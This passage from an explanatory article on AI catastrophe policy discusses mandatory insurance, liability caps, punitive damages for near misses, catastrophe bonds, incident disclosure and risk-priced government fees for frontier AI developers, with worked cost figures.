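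Trout recommends a similar arrangement for frontier AI, in which the government would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialized mutual. The government would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that owned its insurer would be checking itself. Trout does not expect such a mutual to form without a government mandate. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents and would probably benefit from more demand for insurance, although the company did not fund the article.

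The premium alone would hardly affect a large developer. With $20 billion of cover and a 0.1% yearly chance of a full claim, a fair premium is $20 million. A developer that doubled this risk would pay another $20 million, or 0.03% of Anthropic's $67 billion run rate. The insurer's conditions would have more effect. If a developer could not operate without insurance, an insurer could stop the release of an untested model by refusing to cover it. This would help only if the insurer understood the model well enough to know when to refuse.

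Old accident records are little help in setting insurance prices, because AI models change too quickly. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, suggest that insurers base prices on tests of how a system performs today. They think billions of dollars of cover could be available by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Their $50 billion limit would still apply.

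### Ways to make developers pay more of the cost

Stricter liability makes a developer pay for a larger share of the harm. It works best for accidents that cost less than the company is worth, because a developer worth $1.3 trillion could pay far more than current law would require. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes that developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes and for events that could easily have become catastrophes. Victims would sue only the developer, rather than every business that used the model, and the developer would have to carry insurance.

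He would also limit how much the developer has to pay, as American law does for nuclear power. Ordinary insurers cover about the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the nuclear companies jointly cover about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Knowing their largest possible loss made investors and insurers willing to enter the industry. Private coverage of that size would pay for about 0.14% of a $10 trillion disaster. A similar limit for AI would help victims of moderate accidents get paid quickly, but it would widen the gap between the owners' losses and everyone else's, unless the government charged developers for the protection.

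Punitive damages for near misses could partly correct share prices for the cost of a catastrophe. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose work Trout and colleagues discuss, wants courts to charge a developer for the catastrophe that an accident could have become. Suppose an accident does $100 million of harm and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into a $10 trillion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $10 billion. A large developer could pay this sum on top of the damages for the actual harm, but it could never pay for the disaster itself. Investors would then have a reason to care about the worst outcomes. But the court would have to estimate the chance of disaster, and mistaking 1 in 10,000 for 1 in 1,000 would add $9 billion to the damages. Such damages also make liability harder to insure, and some catastrophes might happen without a near miss first.

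Catastrophe bonds raise the money for claims in advance, so claims can be paid even if the company responsible cannot pay them. Investors put, say, $1 billion into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a defined disaster happens, the trust uses their money to pay claims. Otherwise they get it back. The interest rate would also give a market estimate of how likely a disaster is, which share prices do not. If a developer issued such a bond and then cut its testing, investors might demand 4 percentage points above the safe rate instead of 3 when it next issued one. On $1 billion, the difference would cost the developer $10 million a year, and everyone could see it.

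According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), nobody has yet issued a catastrophe bond for AI, because investors and insurers have not agreed on an event that would trigger payment. An earthquake bond can use the earthquake's measured strength as its trigger. An AI bond could use a failure at an AI provider or the withdrawal of a faulty model, but these events may have little to do with how much insured customers lose, so the bond might pay when there was no great harm or fail to pay when there was. Its price could not reflect the risk of extinction either, because investors would have no use for their money afterward.

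Disclosure is a cheaper option, and Trout and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report severe AI incidents, as American rules already do for serious cyberattacks. Insurers and investors need such data to set prices. But better information changes only what investors believe about p. If they thought the added risk in the first example was 0.05 points and learned that it was 0.1, the company's value would fall by another $0.65 billion. The price would then include the owners' full $1.3 billion but still leave out the other $8.7 billion.

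Only one of these measures, a fee paid in advance, could charge developers for the risk of extinction. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers and charge each one according to the risk it creates. A developer that added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster would owe $10 billion that year. The fee would lower its profits, and therefore its share price, before any disaster happened. For extinction, the fee would in effect be a tax, since nobody could make a claim. Trout proposes spending the money on safety research.

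The fee is hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including people at the developers, and use a scoring method designed to reward honest answers, but developers would still stand to gain billions of dollars from a low estimate. Honest experts also disagree widely. If their estimates of the added risk ranged from 0.01 to 1 percentage point, the fee could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion a year, and the upper figure is more than Anthropic's annual revenue.
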